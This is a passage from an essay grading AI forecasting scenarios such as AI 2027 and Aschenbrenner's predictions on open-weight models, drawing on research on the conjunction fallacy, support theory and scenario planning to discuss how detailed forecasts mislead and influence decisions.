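People disagree about this verdict, including in the comments on another evaluation, *How did Leo do*. Private tests and some newer figures suggest a wider gap. If closed models keep pulling away, the divergence Aschenbrenner predicted will have happened later than he said. Still, "far more divergence" within two years is a strong claim, and the measurements up to mid-2026 don't support it.

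He was largely right that the leading companies would keep their methods secret, but his argument also relied on an unstated assumption that secrecy would prevent copying. Instead, other developers worked out how to build reasoning models within months, and some trained their models on the outputs of closed ones.

AI 2027 made a similar mistake about the gap between companies. It put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind in late 2025, but Lifland and Kokotajlo later estimated the real gap among the top American companies at zero to two months. Scenario writers should check such gaps against current measurements before using them.

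### Why detailed stories feel likely

The classic evidence that detail misleads is in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983). They described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the feminist bank teller, which cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

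Critics have objected that some people take "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. That objection applies less to another of the experiments, which used 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events.

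The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by giving it a cause. A scenario writer does the same by putting a wave of cyberattacks before a ban on open-weight models.

Tversky and Kahneman also found a way to reduce the error. When they asked people what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent of respondents gave the higher figure for the second group. When they asked instead how many men out of 100 were in each group, only 25 per cent did. A workshop could therefore ask officials to imagine 100 possible versions of 2028, and to say how many contain a ban and how many contain both attacks and a ban.

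Considering several scenarios can also lead people to give the possible outcomes probabilities that add up to more than one. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes experiments in which he asked experts to work through scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada. As they considered more detailed ways each outcome could happen, they raised its probability without lowering the others enough. Experts who drew on many ideas were more prone to this than those with one big theory, though they usually forecast better.

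Tversky and Derek Koehler had found the same pattern in *Support Theory* (1994). On average, people estimated that 58 per cent of American deaths were from natural causes. When they instead estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three figures added up to 73 per cent.

An official who reads all five British scenarios might give each a 30 per cent chance, which adds up to 150 per cent before allowing for any other future. The official should write the five numbers side by side, add a sixth for "none of these", and adjust them to total 100 per cent.

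### Wrong as a whole, right in its parts

If a scenario has twenty independent steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of happening, all twenty will happen only about 12 per cent of the time. But on average 18 will happen, and there is about a two in three chance that at least 18 will. A grader who marks the whole scenario as either true or false will therefore probably mark it false, even if nearly every step happened.

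The steps in a good scenario also tend to stand or fall together. Suppose there is an even chance that progress is fast or slow. If it is fast, each step has a 99 per cent chance, and if it is slow, 81 per cent. Each step still has a 90 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all twenty happen rises to

½ × 0.99²⁰ + ½ × 0.81²⁰ ≈ 0.42.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland argues that working through a specific sequence of events is valuable even if that sequence is unlikely, though he grants that vague claims are more likely to be true. Aschenbrenner's passage on open models supports this argument because it includes a reason as well as a prediction, so readers can now see which part failed.

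However, getting most parts of a forecast right isn't enough if the wrong part matters most. A comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's article gives the example of an earlier forecast of AI progress by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She was close on how much companies would spend and how much computation they would get for their money. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, and they improved by about 200 per cent. Over five years, the rate she assumed gives a fourfold improvement, while the actual rate gives a 243-fold one. In a scenario about open-weight models, an error in the lag could matter just as much.

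### Do scenarios change what people decide?

Even an inaccurate scenario could be worth writing if it helped people make better decisions, but the experimental evidence for this is limited. Paul Schoemaker reported in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) that management students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. Supporters of the method would hope for this result, since people's ranges are usually too narrow.

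Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015) tested practitioners instead of students, in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. They asked people who plan freight transport to judge infrastructure investments before and after using scenarios. Overall, the experts became neither more nor less confident. They rated an investment more favourably after a scenario in which it was useful and less favourably after one in which it wasn't. Those who used several scenarios also came to prefer more flexible investments.

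The preference for flexibility is the best experimental argument for giving officials more than one scenario. But the experts' judgements also followed the scenarios they were given, so the choice of scenarios matters. If officials respond as the freight planners did, a set like the Centre for Future Generations', which has no scenario where powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, would make them keener on a ban.

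In an experiment with 252 management students, Meissner and Wulf (2013, *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning*) found that a full scenario exercise reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described as a gain or a loss.

None of these studies followed real decisions for years to find out whether they turned out better. A government could run such a test by giving scenarios to a random half of the teams writing plans for AI. Reviewers who didn't know which teams had used the scenarios could then score the plans soon after they were written and again a few years later.

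### When a scenario changes the future

The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1948 about the self-fulfilling prophecy, such as a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, which leads customers to withdraw their money until it does. Similarly, if enough investors read a scenario in which cheap open models cause closed developers' valuations to collapse in 2028, and sell their shares beforehand, they could cause the collapse themselves.

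Imagining a future can also change what people do. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982), in *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance*, described the benefits of cable television to some homeowners in Arizona and asked others to imagine enjoying those benefits themselves. Of those who imagined this, 47 per cent later subscribed, against 20 per cent of the others. Subscribing to cable television is a much smaller decision than joining an AI race, but the result shows why critics worry that stories about a race could encourage one.

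A warning can also prevent what it describes. AI 2027 is meant to do this, and Vice-President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed American regulations to slow frontier AI development, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

Any such effect is probably small for the predictions graded so far, because a story on a website is unlikely to have changed benchmark scores in mid-2025. It matters more for later predictions about governments and disasters. Suppose a scenario gives a 40 per cent chance that someone will use an open model in a major attack on hospitals, and hospitals respond with defences that cut the chance to 10 per cent. A year without an attack would then be weak evidence about whether 40 per cent was a good estimate. Looking at similar hospitals that had made no preparations would be more informative.

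Lifland and colleagues now state that their forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without deliberate slowdowns. Stating this assumption clarifies their predictions, but it could also excuse almost any delay, because some company or government will always have slowed something down. To prevent that, they could list in advance which laws or pauses would count as a slowdown and how many months of delay each could explain.
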